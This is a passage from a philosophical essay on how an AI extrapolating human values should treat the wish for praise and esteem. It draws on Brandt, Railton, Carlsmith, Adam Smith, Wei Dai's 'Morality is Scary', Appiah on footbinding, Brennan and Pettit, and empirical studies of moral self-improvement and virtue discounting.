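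Betty gives up the cause, but the example leaves open whether she would also give up wanting to impress Beatrice. Nora's wish for praise raises a similar question, because it is itself a wish for approval and doesn't hide one. Self-knowledge could weaken it only if she learned something about where it came from.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a person repeatedly bringing the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy, and counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process and irrational otherwise. Nobody may use prestige, rewards or evaluative language to influence the person. Without this rule, a therapist Nora admired might talk her out of wanting praise merely because she wanted the therapist's approval.

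Brandt thought four kinds of mistake left desires vulnerable to fuller knowledge and reflection. Some desires depend on false beliefs. Others come from parents or the surrounding culture, although the person's own experience would never have produced them. Some generalize from unusual examples, and others are exaggerated because of early deprivation.

Suppose Nora's parents praised her brother and ignored her. Her friends now respect her, but she still needs to hear them say so every day. In Brandt's therapy, she would remind herself each time the craving came that it began in a house she left thirty years ago, and that nobody is withholding praise from her now. If the therapy worked, she would lose the craving but keep an ordinary liking for thanks. If her parents had praised her normally, the therapy might not change her desire for praise at all. The love of praiseworthiness can be exaggerated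 too, as in someone who never feels she has done enough because her parents were affectionate only when she succeeded.

Brandt accepted that some desires might resist any amount of reflection, and by his definition these are rational. That is awkward if the deprivation was so severe that Nora's craving never fades, because the worst damage would then produce a rational desire. A desire can also fail the test without being irrational. Allan Gibbard pointed out in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that someone who dwelt vividly on other people's digestion might lose any wish to eat in company.

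Marcus Aurelius used this technique on purpose. He told himself that roast meat was a dead animal and fine wine was grape juice, and he called praise a clapping of tongues. These descriptions are accurate, but so is a description of the old man who stopped Nora in the street to say that the clinic had saved his wife. The philosopher David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that people can represent the same facts in many ways, such as in words or pictures, and that these representations affect their desires differently. Nora could follow the instruction to be vivid by picturing either the tongues or the old man.

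### Asking a better-informed Nora

Peter Railton's 1986 article *Moral Realism* suggests a different test, based on what an improved version of a person would want the actual person to want. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, wants a glass of milk because it would remind him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who reasons without error and has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances. Even if Lonnie-Plus isn't thirsty himself, he would want Lonnie to want to drink clear fluids.

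Nora-Plus would know exactly how good Nora's conduct was. If Smith was right that people need others' agreement less when they are sure of their own merit, Nora-Plus might care little for praise. But she would also know that Nora works in doubt and will abandon her plan for a second clinic without some thanks. So an AI might drop the wish for praise if it asked what Nora-Plus wants for herself, but keep it if it asked what she wants for Nora.

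Other philosophers doubted that anyone could be such an adviser. David Sobel argued in 1994 that an adviser would have to know what living each possible life is like, and that some lives can only be experienced by people who don't know the alternatives. One of his examples is an Amish person who has no idea what else society offers. Similarly, a woman who has never been admired may live contentedly in obscurity, while a former celebrity would find the same life humiliating. An adviser who remembered being famous could not experience obscurity as the first woman does. Sobel considered making the adviser forget each life before trying the next, but saw no good reason to trust her reaction when all the memories came back.

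Connie Rosati added in 1995 that what people get out of an experience depends on their character. A thin-skinned adviser would feel the town's contempt in a way that a thick-skinned one could not, and nobody can be both at once. If we changed Nora-Plus enough for her to appreciate every kind of life, Nora could reasonably ask why she should defer to this stranger's opinion.

Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argued in a talk that critics and defenders of idealization both overlook that it can play very different roles. In Nora's case, correcting her belief about who paid for the clinic is different from giving her a new temperament. She would accept the correction at once, but a change of temperament needs some other justification.

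Carlsmith looked for that justification in three places. The first was to specify the ideal conditions without mentioning the person's attitudes, for example as full information. But a being with full information might be nothing like the person it started from. Carlsmith imagines a "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world consists of tiny mirrored machines that compute something ordinary Joe cannot understand. The order in which someone learns things could also change where they end up. One possible Nora first reads the Stoics and learns to shrug at the town's opinion. Another first spends a year nursing a dying parent, whom nobody else thanks or visits, and concludes that thanks matter a great deal. Each later learns everything the other knows, but interprets it in light of what she already believes.

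We might instead use the person's actual attitudes to choose the procedure, as Yudkowsky does when he refers to the people we wish we were. Carlsmith replies that people are often undecided about this too, and can be wrong. He also asks why a desire about desires should prevail. In his example, Harriet has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail, and wishes she didn't. Both desires are hers. Most of us side with her wish to be rid of the sadism, but perhaps because we think sadism is bad. We can't rely on a similar judgment when Nora wishes she cared less about praise, because the dispute is about whether there is anything wrong with caring.

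Finally, letting the idealized person choose the procedure is circular, and Carlsmith points out that almost any procedure could pass this test. Someone brainwashed into making paperclips, for example, might sincerely endorse the brainwashing.

Carlsmith still sees a use for idealized selves. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks, so he has good reason to think it would be a mistake. He suggests treating these versions as advisers, whom the actual person can listen to or overrule. Likewise, hardly any plausible version of Nora would pay for applause she knew was fake. But different versions of her might well disagree about honest thanks, and then Nora would have to decide for herself what kind of person to be. An AI acting on her behalf could not find that decision by extrapolating further, because she has not made it yet.

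### What people say they wish to be

Psychologists have asked thousands of people which of their traits they would like to change. Reynolds (2020), writing for the British Psychological Society, cites a 2016 study in which 78 per cent wanted more of at least one of five broad traits, such as extraversion or conscientiousness. The answers give some idea of people's ideals, but they bear only indirectly on the wish for praise.

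In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) had 800 people rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. They also asked 958 people who knew the participants well what changes they would like to see in them. Both groups were less interested in changes to morally important traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, than in changes to traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. This held after accounting for people's current traits. Participants' wishes for moral change also matched their actual shortcomings less closely than their wishes for other changes did.

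A weak wish to become more honest suggests that becoming more worthy of praise is not urgent for most people. It doesn't mean that honesty is missing from their ideal, because they may think they are honest enough already.

In two studies reported in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, Gander and Wagner (2023) asked 2,792 German-speaking and 6,787 English-speaking adults how much they wanted to change each of 24 good qualities, such as bravery and kindness. The scale ran from "much less than I currently am" to "much more". On average, participants wanted more of all 24, by 0.62 standard deviations in one study and 0.64 in the other. Humility, which in this list includes letting one's accomplishments speak for themselves, is the quality closest to caring less about praise. It was the only one for which the wish for more was small in both studies.

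In the German-speaking study, 1,018 people also each picked one quality to work on for eight weeks, from the five they most wanted to increase. Sixteen per cent picked self-regulation, 3 per cent honesty and 1 per cent humility. These participants had signed up for a programme to improve their well-being, so they may have been looking for whatever would make them happier. But the English-speaking participants had not signed up for such a programme, and their wishes followed a very similar pattern.

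Gander and Wagner also tested what made people want a quality. People wanted it more if it tended to go with well-being (standardized coefficients of 0.23 and 0.11 in the two studies), and less if it was closely connected with moral character (−0.14 and −0.09). How highly society valued the quality made little difference (0.04 and 0.09). When the researchers considered all these influences together, only the connection with well-being mattered in both studies.

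Sun and other colleagues found something similar when they asked 1,818 people for one change that would make them more moral. People most often wanted to be more compassionate, and they were most motivated when they thought the change would benefit them. According to PsyPost's *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral* (2023), the researchers acknowledged as a limitation that they asked about changes people would like to make, not changes they were already trying to make.

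These findings complicate the step from what a person knows to who she wishes to be. Nora may wish she cared less about praise because she thinks she would be calmer, not because she thinks the wish is unworthy. That belief could be wrong, since people who feel respected also tend to be happier. If she learned that she would be lonelier without the wish, her ideal might change. An AI would therefore have to correct her beliefs about what makes people happy before it consulted her ideal.

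We also can't expect vainer people to be more likely to disown their vanity. Gander and Wagner review earlier research that found no correlation between how narcissistic people were and how much they wanted to change that trait. Narcissism involves more than a strong desire for admiration, but the result suggests that many people with that desire would not think an AI should correct it.

People do act on such wishes to some extent, though their stated ideals predict only small changes. *Change goals robustly predict trait growth* (2020) combined data from several studies that followed people over time. Over 16 weeks, people with strong goals to become more extraverted or emotionally stable gained about 0.16 standard deviations more than people with average goals. For agreeableness, the broad trait closest to compassion, the difference was only about 0.05.

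### How the wish for praise can shape the ideal

Someone who tells a researcher that she wants to be more compassionate may be trying to make a good impression, and even in private she may be trying to think well of herself. In their review of research on morality and the self, Leach and Iyer (2023) conclude that the desires to think well of oneself and to stay consistent can outweigh the desire to improve. Gander and Wagner found that people's self-ratings agreed less with ratings by partners, friends and relatives for honesty than for any other quality (a correlation of 0.17, compared with a median of 0.37). This may be partly because friends judge honesty poorly, but people who say they are honest enough may also be wrong.

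A sincere ideal could also have grown out of the wish for approval, as Byrnes proposes. Sun and Goodwin found that people who knew the participants wanted them to change in much the same ways as the participants themselves wanted to. We would expect this if people learn their ideals from those around them, but also if everyone shares the same standards. The small effect of society's values in the study of good qualities is some evidence against a strong social influence. However, the researchers used regional averages, and they think people's beliefs about what their own circle values would probably matter more.

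Nora's idea of the person she wishes to be is therefore not an independent test of her wish for praise. It could be biased for or against that wish, depending on whom she wants to please.

An AI could find out how much this matters by consulting two models of Nora, one with the wish for praise and one without it.

| Nora with the wish | Nora without the wish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| wants to keep it | would want it back | both favour keeping it |
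| wants to lose it | is glad to be without it | both favour dropping it |
| wants to keep it | is glad to be without it | each is content as she is |
| wants to lose it | would want it back | each would rather be the other |

If both models agree on whether to keep the wish, it doesn't matter that the wish influenced one of them. The AI could still be wrong, because both models assume the same upbringing, but that is ordinary uncertainty. It could reduce this by adding a model of Nora as she would be if she had grown up among people with different tastes.

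The test becomes circular when each modelled Nora is content as she is. The answer then depends entirely on which Nora the AI asks, and neither has a better claim to represent the ideal. This may be common, since people often adapt to having or lacking a desire. If each would rather be the other, Nora is muddled in Yudkowsky's sense, because she would be dissatisfied either way.

### Wanting praise without wanting it counted

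Nora might still wish for esteem after learning and reflecting more, yet not want an AI to act on that wish. Similarly, a judge who loves her son should refuse to hear his case, but she has no reason to want to love him less. Conversely, a man may be ashamed of how much he minds being forgotten and still hope that somebody remembers his birthday.

Her answer may also depend on what the AI would do. If she loves deserved praise, she may be glad for the AI to tell the town who paid. But she may not want it to coax her neighbours into gratitude, because she wants their admiration to be their own response to what she did. She would probably want her love of praiseworthiness counted, but an AI would have to satisfy it by leaving her something worth doing and letting her do it, rather than by building a clinic for her.

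Yudkowsky's procedure settles this question first, so the AI has to rely on the answer Nora gives before she has done all the learning and reflecting. She may say no only because she is embarrassed to admit how much she wants the town's applause. The bias that affects her ideal can therefore also affect this decision, so the AI should ask again if she comes to understand herself better.

### Whether removing the wish needs strong agreement

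When people's extrapolated wishes are uncertain, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be "conservative about saying 'yes'" and to "listen carefully for 'no.'" Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. In his proposal, the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity toward a particular future.

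An AI that altered living people so that they no longer wanted praise would clearly be steering them. It would need strong agreement, which it probably wouldn't get. In Yudkowsky's scheme, a firm preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled preference held by 60 per cent. Even if most people mildly wished that nobody cared about praise, a small minority who valued caring about it could block the change.

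An AI could also leave people as they are and omit the wish for esteem from its models of what they would want. This changes nobody's mind, but it may be less cautious than it looks. If the AI modeled Nora as never having cared about being thanked, it might predict different choices about friendship, work and public life, and it would then impose those choices on the real Nora, who does care. If the omission affected that much, it should also need strong agreement. Declining to arrange praise for someone needs much less.

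By the end of the passage, Yudkowsky no longer insisted on these rules for the starting procedure, because demanding too much consensus might make the procedure too hard to improve. But he also said that it should not already have taken steps that are hard to reverse. Removing everyone's wish for praise could be such a step, since people without it might see no reason to restore it. Someone who wanted to care less about praise could still ask the AI for help without committing anyone else.

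## Whose standards the praise would follow

An AI that kept Nora's wish for praise would also have to consider the people whose praise she wants. Wanting the town's admiration means wanting to be whatever the town admires. That gives her a reason to build a clinic if her neighbours admire people who build them, but it would give her a reason to do nothing if they believed that decent people leave the sick to their families.

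### Living in other people's opinion

In his *Discourse on the Origin and the Foundations of Inequality Among Men*, written in 1754, Rousseau gave the classic account of how the wish to be praised goes wrong. He distinguished *amour de soi*, the concern for one's own preservation that animals also have, from *amour-propre*, the desire to rank well in comparison with others. He supposed that the earliest humans lived mostly alone and had no *amour-propre*, and that it began when families settled near one another and gathered to sing and dance. Each person started to look at the others and to want to be looked at, and the best dancer or the strongest man won the most regard.

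Later, once people owned property and depended on one another's labour, they needed to have the qualities that others valued or pretend to have them. What people were and what they seemed to be became different things. Rousseau concluded that a savage lives within himself, while a member of society lives in other people's opinion.

Better information would solve part of this problem, because a pretender fails once his audience knows the facts. But it would not help with Rousseau's dancers, because the best dancer really did dance best, and the trouble was how much his neighbours came to care about it.

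Smith translated passages from the *Discourse* for the *Edinburgh Review* in 1756. In a chapter added to *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* in 1790, he described an audience whose standards are wrong even when nobody deceives it. He called the disposition to admire the rich and powerful, and to despise or neglect the poor, "the great and most universal cause of the corruption of our moral sentiments". Liberty Fund's *Portrait of Adam Smith* explains this through his theory of sympathy. Sharing someone's joy is pleasant and sharing their sorrow is not, so we approve too readily of visibly successful people. Smith did not expect people to lose this disposition, and thought social order depended on it.

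Smith thought that in ordinary trades virtue and success usually go together, because a craftsman depends on neighbours who can judge his work. At a royal court, success depends on the favour of ignorant and proud superiors, so flatterers often do better than people of ability. People imitate the great, so even their vices become fashionable. Vain men boast of fashionable debauchery that they secretly disapprove of and may not even practise. Smith says they want praise for things they do not think praiseworthy, and are ashamed of virtues they practise in secret.

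Such a man can still tell that his audience is wrong. Someone who had fully absorbed the fashion could not, and would think that following it was making her a better person.

### "Morality is Scary"

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI, thinks most people are in that position. In "Morality is Scary", a 2021 post, he argued that many alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act on human values, assume that people suspect they are confused about morality and are eager to reason their way out. He argued that this describes only moral philosophers and the researchers themselves. His example was a passage by Carlsmith, who sometimes consults an imaginary "ghost" version of himself. The ghost has unlimited time and patience, can travel anywhere, and sees other people's lives as vividly as its own. Carlsmith would be inclined to listen if the ghost told him not to do something.

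Dai thought that *The Status Game*, by the journalist Will Storr, described most people better. Storr says that people display morality to gain status. He thinks that people who feel good about a good deed nobody saw are enjoying the approval of an imaginary audience, much as Mandeville said of silent benefactors. In Storr's account, evolution supplied only a few vague instructions, such as to appear virtuous and to favour one's own group, and each society made up the rest. The Malagasy of Madagascar, for example, have a taboo against eating a blind hen. Marie Stopes, the birth-control pioneer whom readers of *The Guardian* voted Woman of the Millennium, was an antisemite and a eugenicist. Yet people experience their own society's rules as facts. In one study that Storr cites, people found it easier to believe that God could change the laws of physics than that he could change moral truths.

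Storr thinks the status game is useful because people put others' interests first to gain status. Dai was more pessimistic and thought that even if researchers solved the alignment problem, the future would probably not be safe from suffering and waste on an enormous scale. Part of him feared many such futures more than one in which an AI wiped out all life to make paperclips.

In the discussion below the post, a commenter pointed out that people with a superintelligent adviser could go on changing their minds. Dai explained the danger more exactly by asking what would happen if they wanted the AI to make them more moral, and by that partly meant having fewer doubts about the moral beliefs they already held.

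A later reviewer wished Dai had described such a future concretely. As a small example, suppose Nora's neighbours believe illness is usually a punishment, and admire donors who treat only the blameless. Nora wants to be good, so she asks the AI to help her stop pitying the patients her clinic turns away. Her neighbours ask for the same help, partly to show one another how firm they are. The AI does as they ask, and afterwards nobody in the town feels the pity that might have led them to reconsider.

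### The replies to Dai

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, denied that there are two kinds of people. She said that moral philosophers also play a status game, in a group that awards status for different things. Dai agreed, and said he worried that AI would disrupt that game in dangerous ways. Her point supports his argument more than it weakens it, because if everyone plays the game, nobody is outside it to correct the rules.

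They disagreed about what people's values are. Kosoy thinks that values are largely genetic and fixed, that they include some concern for other people's happiness, and that status games determine only which values people claim to have. If she is right, an AI that learned people's real values could ignore the ones they only claim. Dai asked for her reasons, and she referred him to theories of signalling like Hanson's. He observed that whatever concern people have for others had not stopped them from committing atrocities in the name of morality. The theory also doesn't easily explain people like Nora's neighbours, who would want to lose their pity even if nobody would know, when claiming a value would gain them nothing.

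Kosoy also proposed a way to stop people from imposing their standards on one another. Each person would get a private utopia, as separate from other people's as they liked, and an AI would settle the terms through two rounds of bargaining. In the first round, it would evaluate every outcome for a person as though everyone else's experiences already suited that person perfectly. In her example, someone disgusted by gay sex would then gain nothing by preventing strangers from having it. The result would be everyone's fallback in the second round, in which people's actual preferences would count and they could make trades.

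Nora's wish for praise is also a preference about what other people experience. In the first round, the AI would treat her neighbours' admiration as already given, so the wish would get her nothing. In the second, she could get their admiration only on terms they accepted.

Dai replied that competition for status is a huge part of people's lives, and that he was not sure how such isolated utopias would work. He also asked what would stop someone from creating low-status people in order to feel superior to them. Kosoy admitted that her scheme would allow this, although it would forbid simulating existing people without their consent. Her scheme therefore does more to protect people from their neighbours' standards than to improve their own.

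Another commenter suggested that an AI should act only on values people understand fairly well, such as wanting to avoid extinction, while people keep reflecting on the rest. Dai doubted that even this value is well understood. If avoiding catastrophe includes preventing people's values from being corrupted, the AI has to distinguish corruption from other changes in values.

In a separate exchange, Dai asked Carlsmith whether the ghost would inherit his desire for status. Carlsmith said it would start out valuing status as much as he does, but it stands outside society and cannot get any in the normal way. He expected it to care less about what happened to him as it looked at the world as a whole, though it could still consider his wish for status when advising him. Dai saw no reason to imagine his own ideal self this way and remained unsure how idealization should handle status.

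Dai was no more hopeful in a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. Responding to proposals to cultivate people's ability to reflect and to organize public debate so that better arguments win, he wrote that people disagree about which arguments are better, and that the vast majority lack the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well. He again called morality largely a status game. He added that people ignore this because admitting it lowers their status, and that this may be impossible to fix. He thinks a solution would require at least a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to make progress on philosophical questions, and that the result would have to convince everyone.

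The evidence that most people's morality is a status game is thin. Storr says that only 31 of 11,672 organ donations in one American study were anonymous, but many living donors give a kidney to a relative, who would almost certainly know who the donor was. The experiments on unseen honesty also suggest that many people follow moral standards when they have no status to gain. But this does not answer Dai's main worry, because a person can sincerely follow her group's standards in secret even when those standards are terrible.

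For the same reason, removing the wish for praise would not solve the problem. If an AI took away Nora's wish for praise and left her wish to deserve it, she would still judge what deserves praise by the standards she learned in the town.

### Replacing the audience with a better judge

Smith's remedy is to consult the impartial spectator instead of the actual audience. Sivertsen illustrates this with a scene from Shakespeare's *Henry IV, Part 2*. The Lord Chief Justice, who once sent Prince Hal to prison, refuses to flatter him or beg forgiveness when Hal is about to be crowned. Instead, he asks Hal to imagine being a king whose own son had defied the law. Hal realizes that he would have wanted the son in prison, and he keeps the judge in office.

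Hal corrects his judgment by a standard he already held. He believed that a king's son should obey the law, and only had to stop making an exception for himself. Impartiality helps much less when everyone shares the same mistake. Smith's example, in the part of his book about custom, is the abandonment of newborn babies by their parents, which almost all the Greek states allowed. Plato and Aristotle approved of the practice, though they had no stake in any particular case.

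Smith means a different weakness when he admits that the inner spectator is partly "of mortal extraction". The spectator hesitates when he faces a hostile crowd, though even then his verdict is perhaps not "absolutely altered or perverted". Custom can do more harm than a crowd, because a Greek father who abandoned a baby might not have hesitated at all.

Smith saw a similar problem in the appeal to God, the only judge he thought could fully console the innocent. Some religious writers had described worship as the only virtue that God rewards. Smith quotes a sermon in which the French preacher Massillon told army officers that their years of hardship had earned them nothing in heaven, while a single day of it, offered to God, might have earned them eternal happiness. Smith thought this went against all our moral sentiments. He suggested that such writers excelled at devotion and that everyone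 tends to overrate their own strengths. People who imagine a perfect judge are liable to give him their own standards, and the designers of an extrapolation could make the same mistake.

In Smith's defence, he rejected both the abandonment of infants and Massillon's view of merit. He believed that a natural sense of praiseworthiness forces us to admire inventors, lawgivers and poets, whatever preachers tell us. He also argued that no society could survive if people generally behaved as badly as its worst customs. This is a reason to expect most of a society's standards to be tolerable, but we cannot use it to tell which ones are not.

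### How footbinding became shameful

In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argued that the wish for esteem can help end bad customs once people change their minds about what is honourable. He discussed duelling, footbinding and the Atlantic slave trade. According to Kirkus Reviews' notice of the book, people already knew the arguments against all three, and Appiah credits changing ideas of honour with ending them. Argument alone had done little to stop duelling, for example. The Independent's review notes that the church had long considered it immoral, Enlightenment philosophers had thought it irrational, and states all over Europe had made it a crime.

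In China, families bound young girls' feet so tightly that the bones broke and the feet stayed a few inches long. Small feet were a sign of respectability, and families looked for them in a bride. Princeton Alumni Weekly reports that Appiah found footbinding withstood all moral appeals and disappeared only when national honour seemed to be at stake. That happened in the 1890s, after China lost a war to Japan and its scholars began to compare it anxiously with other countries. In 1898 the reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor that footbinding exposed China to ridicule abroad.

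Reformers and missionaries founded societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In one rural county south of Beijing, almost every girl had bound feet around 1890, and hardly any did by 1919.

The pledges helped because a family that stopped alone would have ruined its daughter's chances of marrying. Suppose every family dislikes footbinding, and acting on that conviction is worth 1 point. Approval is worth 4 points to a family if all the others do as it does, and proportionately less if fewer do. While everyone binds, each family gets 4 points, and one that stopped alone would get only 1. If all stopped together, each would get 5. Once more than three families in eight have stopped, the others do better by joining them.

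Honour may not have been the main reason footbinding ended. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates have argued that footbinding kept girls sitting at handwork such as spinning, and declined when factory-made cloth made that work less profitable. Harvey (2011), in *Analysing honour*, quotes a stronger version of Appiah's thesis, that practices end "only when they come into conflict with honour", but three cases are too few to establish that.

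The history of footbinding should also worry anyone who hopes to improve morality through honour. The reformers cared about foreign opinion largely because foreign powers had defeated China, and their concern comes close to the admiration of power that Smith blamed for corrupting moral judgment. In this case it supported a humane reform, but the same powers also admired conquest, and a wish for their respect could equally have been a reason to build an empire.

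Appiah knows that people have also murdered for honour. In Times Higher Education's *Unshackling a great notion*, he says he wants to "democratise honour", and that honour can help get people to do the right thing. Moral reformers may therefore need people to wish for esteem, which is a good reason not to remove that wish from everyone. But people had to recognize that footbinding was cruel before they could use honour against it.

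### If the audience improved too

Yudkowsky's condition that people "had grown up farther together" suggests another answer, although he does not apply it to praise. The AI would extrapolate Nora's neighbours along with her, so she would want the good opinion of people who also knew more and were closer to their own ideals. They would know whether she or the mayor had paid for the clinic. If they wished they were less impressed by wealth, they would be. As they came to resemble Smith's informed and unbiased judges, their praise would move closer to what Nora deserved.

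This works well for facts, since neighbours who learn who paid will all credit the same person. For standards, it assumes that people who reflect longer will come to agree about what is admirable. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a comment in an online discussion, flatly denies that all human values would converge after "reflection". Carlsmith told Dai that, if he had to guess, even one person's conclusions would depend a fair amount on where they started. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* offers an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) that starts from what humans have evolved to value. A shared biology could explain why people everywhere want approval, but it may not give them the same idea of what deserves approval. People in the small-scale societies that Sznycer studied took pride in rather different things.

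Growing up together could also lead the extrapolated neighbours to agree for bad reasons, because they too would want one another's praise. In the footbinding example, every family kept a custom it disliked. Knowing more about the harm to girls' feet would not have been enough, because the families also needed to learn what the others thought and to stop together. An AI should therefore check whether its modelled neighbours agree because the arguments convinced them or because none of them wants to be the first to differ. It could ask each of them what they would admire if nobody else learned their answer.

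Suppose half the town admires Nora for offering free treatment, and the other half believes that charity degrades the people who accept it. Both halves know all the facts, and neither is afraid to speak. Then there is no single answer to how much praise Nora deserves. If the AI counted only the half that agrees with her, it would be choosing her audience to flatter her. Counting only what both halves admire, such as her honesty about the accounts, would be closer to Yudkowsky's idea of acting where people's wishes agree. But it would leave out much of what she hoped to be admired for. The parliamentary approach of Dale and Saad could give both standards some influence over what the AI does, but it would not make the two halves agree on what to admire.

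The AI could still tell the town who paid for the clinic and let each half judge Nora by its own standards. It would have to take sides only if it did more for her reputation, for example by advising her what to build next to be admired, or by persuading her critics to admire her. Dai's worry applies to the advice in particular, because an AI that gave it to everyone would strengthen whatever standards the town already had.

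## Whether esteem can be given to everyone, and whether a machine could supply it

Even a town with sound standards could not give everyone as much esteem as they want. An AI that honoured this wish would have to make esteem less scarce or supply it from outside the town.

### Why esteem is scarce

In *The Hidden Economy of Esteem* (2000), the economist Brennan and the philosopher Pettit compared esteem to goods that people compete for in a market. People compete for it partly because esteem requires attention, and people can notice only so much. However well Nora runs her clinic, she gets no credit from people who never notice it.

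The other reason is that esteem depends on comparison. Not everybody can be more intelligent than average, for example. Brennan and Pettit think comparison matters even for honesty and kindness, which everyone could have at once, because we esteem people for these qualities largely when they stand out from what is usual. A householder who clears litter from the pavement earns much more admiration if nobody else in the street does it than if everyone does.

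Suppose three people volunteer at the clinic, and the esteem each receives equals their monthly hours minus the average.

| What happens | Ann | Ben | Cara | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 hours, esteem −2 | 4 hours, esteem 0 | 6 hours, esteem +2 | 4 hours |
| Only Ben gives three more hours | 2 hours, esteem −3 | 7 hours, esteem +2 | 6 hours, esteem +1 | 5 hours |
| All three give three more hours | 5 hours, esteem −2 | 7 hours, esteem 0 | 9 hours, esteem +2 | 7 hours |

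Ben gains esteem by doing more, but Ann and Cara lose some, which gives them a reason to do more too. Once all three do more, the clinic gets 21 hours a month instead of 12, but nobody has more esteem than at the start.

The example exaggerates the effect of comparison, because Brennan and Pettit claim only that it accounts for a significant part of esteem. If half of Ben's esteem came from his hours and half from the comparison, it would rise from 2 to 3.5 if all three did more, and to 4.5 if only he did. Everyone can also escape contempt at the same time, as dog-owners do in a town where they all clean up after their dogs. But when nearly everyone cleans up, an owner who doesn't is despised more.

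The patients benefit from the volunteers' rivalry even if the volunteers don't. But nobody benefits when people compete for attention instead. If every donor pays for a larger plaque, each plaque is as easy to overlook as before, and the donors have less money. Brennan later worried about relying on esteem to support good conduct, according to the UNC Philosophy Department's *In Honor of Geoffrey Brennan* (2022). If social norms come from self-interest, people may have only prudential reasons to follow them.

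These limits mostly don't apply to recognition, the acknowledgement of someone's standing as a person. When a town lets one more resident vote, the other residents still have their votes. A fair hearing takes some of the town's attention, but the town doesn't have to rank the speakers. An AI could therefore try to secure recognition for everyone, but not admiration.

### Many communities, many rankings

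More people can come first in a town with a choir, a chess club and a gardening society than in a town where people admire only wealth. People already look for audiences that suit them. Brennan and Pettit describe academics who argue that teaching should count for more than research, or who compare themselves only with others in their specialism.

More communities don't automatically mean more esteem, because people in each community judge one another against its own average. Suppose Ann is 3 above the average in the choir and 3 below it in the gardening society, while Ben is the reverse. If both groups matter equally to them, each has a total of zero. If each cares twice as much about the group in which they do well, their different priorities give each a total of 2 × 3 − 3 = 3.

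The philosopher Robert Nozick defended this kind of diversity in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) because he thought a society could best avoid large differences in self-esteem if its members had no common view of which qualities mattered most. But he also imagined a man in a mountain village who makes 15 of 150 basketball shots, when everyone else there makes one. The man thinks he is very good until the professional player Jerry West arrives. Separate rankings help only while people care about the local comparison. They help less if the whole town values the choir more than the gardening society, or if Nora wants the whole town's admiration and not just the gardeners'.

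### Seeking praise openly

People can also lose esteem by trying to get it. In *States that are essentially by-products*, Elster described states that can come about only as by-products of actions taken for other ends. Spontaneity is one, because a person who tries to be spontaneous is already too deliberate. Elster also applied the idea to showing off, and Brennan and Pettit quote his rule that "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress".

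Esteem does not fit the definition exactly. Nora cannot become spontaneous by trying, even in private, but she could win admiration by trying if nobody realised she was. The attempt fails if her neighbours think she is kind to patients in order to impress people, because her kindness is then no longer evidence of how she would behave unobserved.

Brennan and Pettit point out that this inference holds for virtue but not for skill. A pianist who obviously wants to impress us may seem immodest, but we can still hear how well she plays. Even for virtue, they think a moderate wish for esteem does little harm. Someone wholly indifferent to what others think of him strikes most people as shameless. They suggest that Oskar Schindler, who saved his Jewish workers from the Nazi death camps, may have found the workers' low opinion of him hard to bear. We would still rank him far above a less vain man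 who did nothing.

Brennan and Pettit also describe a "virtual" way of pursuing esteem, in which the wish for it plays no active part in someone's planning. Nora might think only about the patients from day to day, and notice her wish for thanks only if the thanks stopped. Her neighbours would have no vanity to detect, and her kindness would be genuine. But if the thanks stopped, a virtual pursuer would change what she does, while a person who ranked deserving praise above receiving it, as Smith recommends, would carry on with the clinic.

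### How much credit an audience costs

Kraft-Todd, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2023), in *Virtue Discounting*, measured how much less credit people get for good deeds that others can see. In 14 experiments with 9,360 participants, they described a woman who had been generous or impartial, either in private or in public. Participants rated her generosity or impartiality from 0 to 100. Her average rating was 82 when she acted privately and 72 when she acted publicly. The public rating was about 13 points lower for generosity (71 against 84) and 7 points lower for impartiality (73 against 80).

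These averages probably overstate the effect of publicity alone. In the first six experiments, the public version described the woman as especially generous or impartial when others were watching, which suggests something about her motive as well as her audience. In two later experiments, the descriptions said only whether other people knew about her behavior, and one version didn't mention an audience. Generous women scored about 6 points lower when their generosity was public than when no audience was mentioned, and publicity made no detectable difference to impartial women's scores.

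Kraft-Todd and colleagues report that participants gave public benefactors less credit mainly because they thought such people were less likely to be acting on principle. The suspicion that benefactors wanted a reputation mattered much less. Publicity did not reduce the credit given when observers knew the person's motives.

*Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) found a harsher reaction to people whose selfish motives were known. Participants read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. They rated him as less moral if she worked at a homeless shelter (4.75 on a nine-point scale) than if she worked at a coffee shop (5.62). People who read both versions rated the two men about equally, and thought the work at the shelter did more good.

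Newman and Cain explain this by what readers compare him with. A selfish volunteer at a shelter makes them think of an unselfish one, while a selfish volunteer at a coffee shop doesn't make them think of charity. They tested the explanation with a businessman who wanted more customers. He scored 5.70 if he gave millions to charity and 6.34 if he spent the money on advertising, a difference just short of statistical significance. But when participants also read what he could have done instead, he scored 6.53 for the donation and 5.49 for the advertising. *When Charitable Acts Are ‘Tainted’ by Personal Gain*, from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes Newman saying that the effect "can be framed away".

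Suspicion can also harm the people whom charity is meant to help. In another experiment, participants imagined running a charity and choosing a fundraiser. On average, they would give up about $173,000 for the charity to avoid hiring a man who made a larger profit from the event. When they imagined running a corporation, they would give up about $59,000. The volunteer, the businessman and the fundraiser all wanted something other than esteem, so people might judge Nora's wish for credit more gently.

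### Praise that an AI arranges

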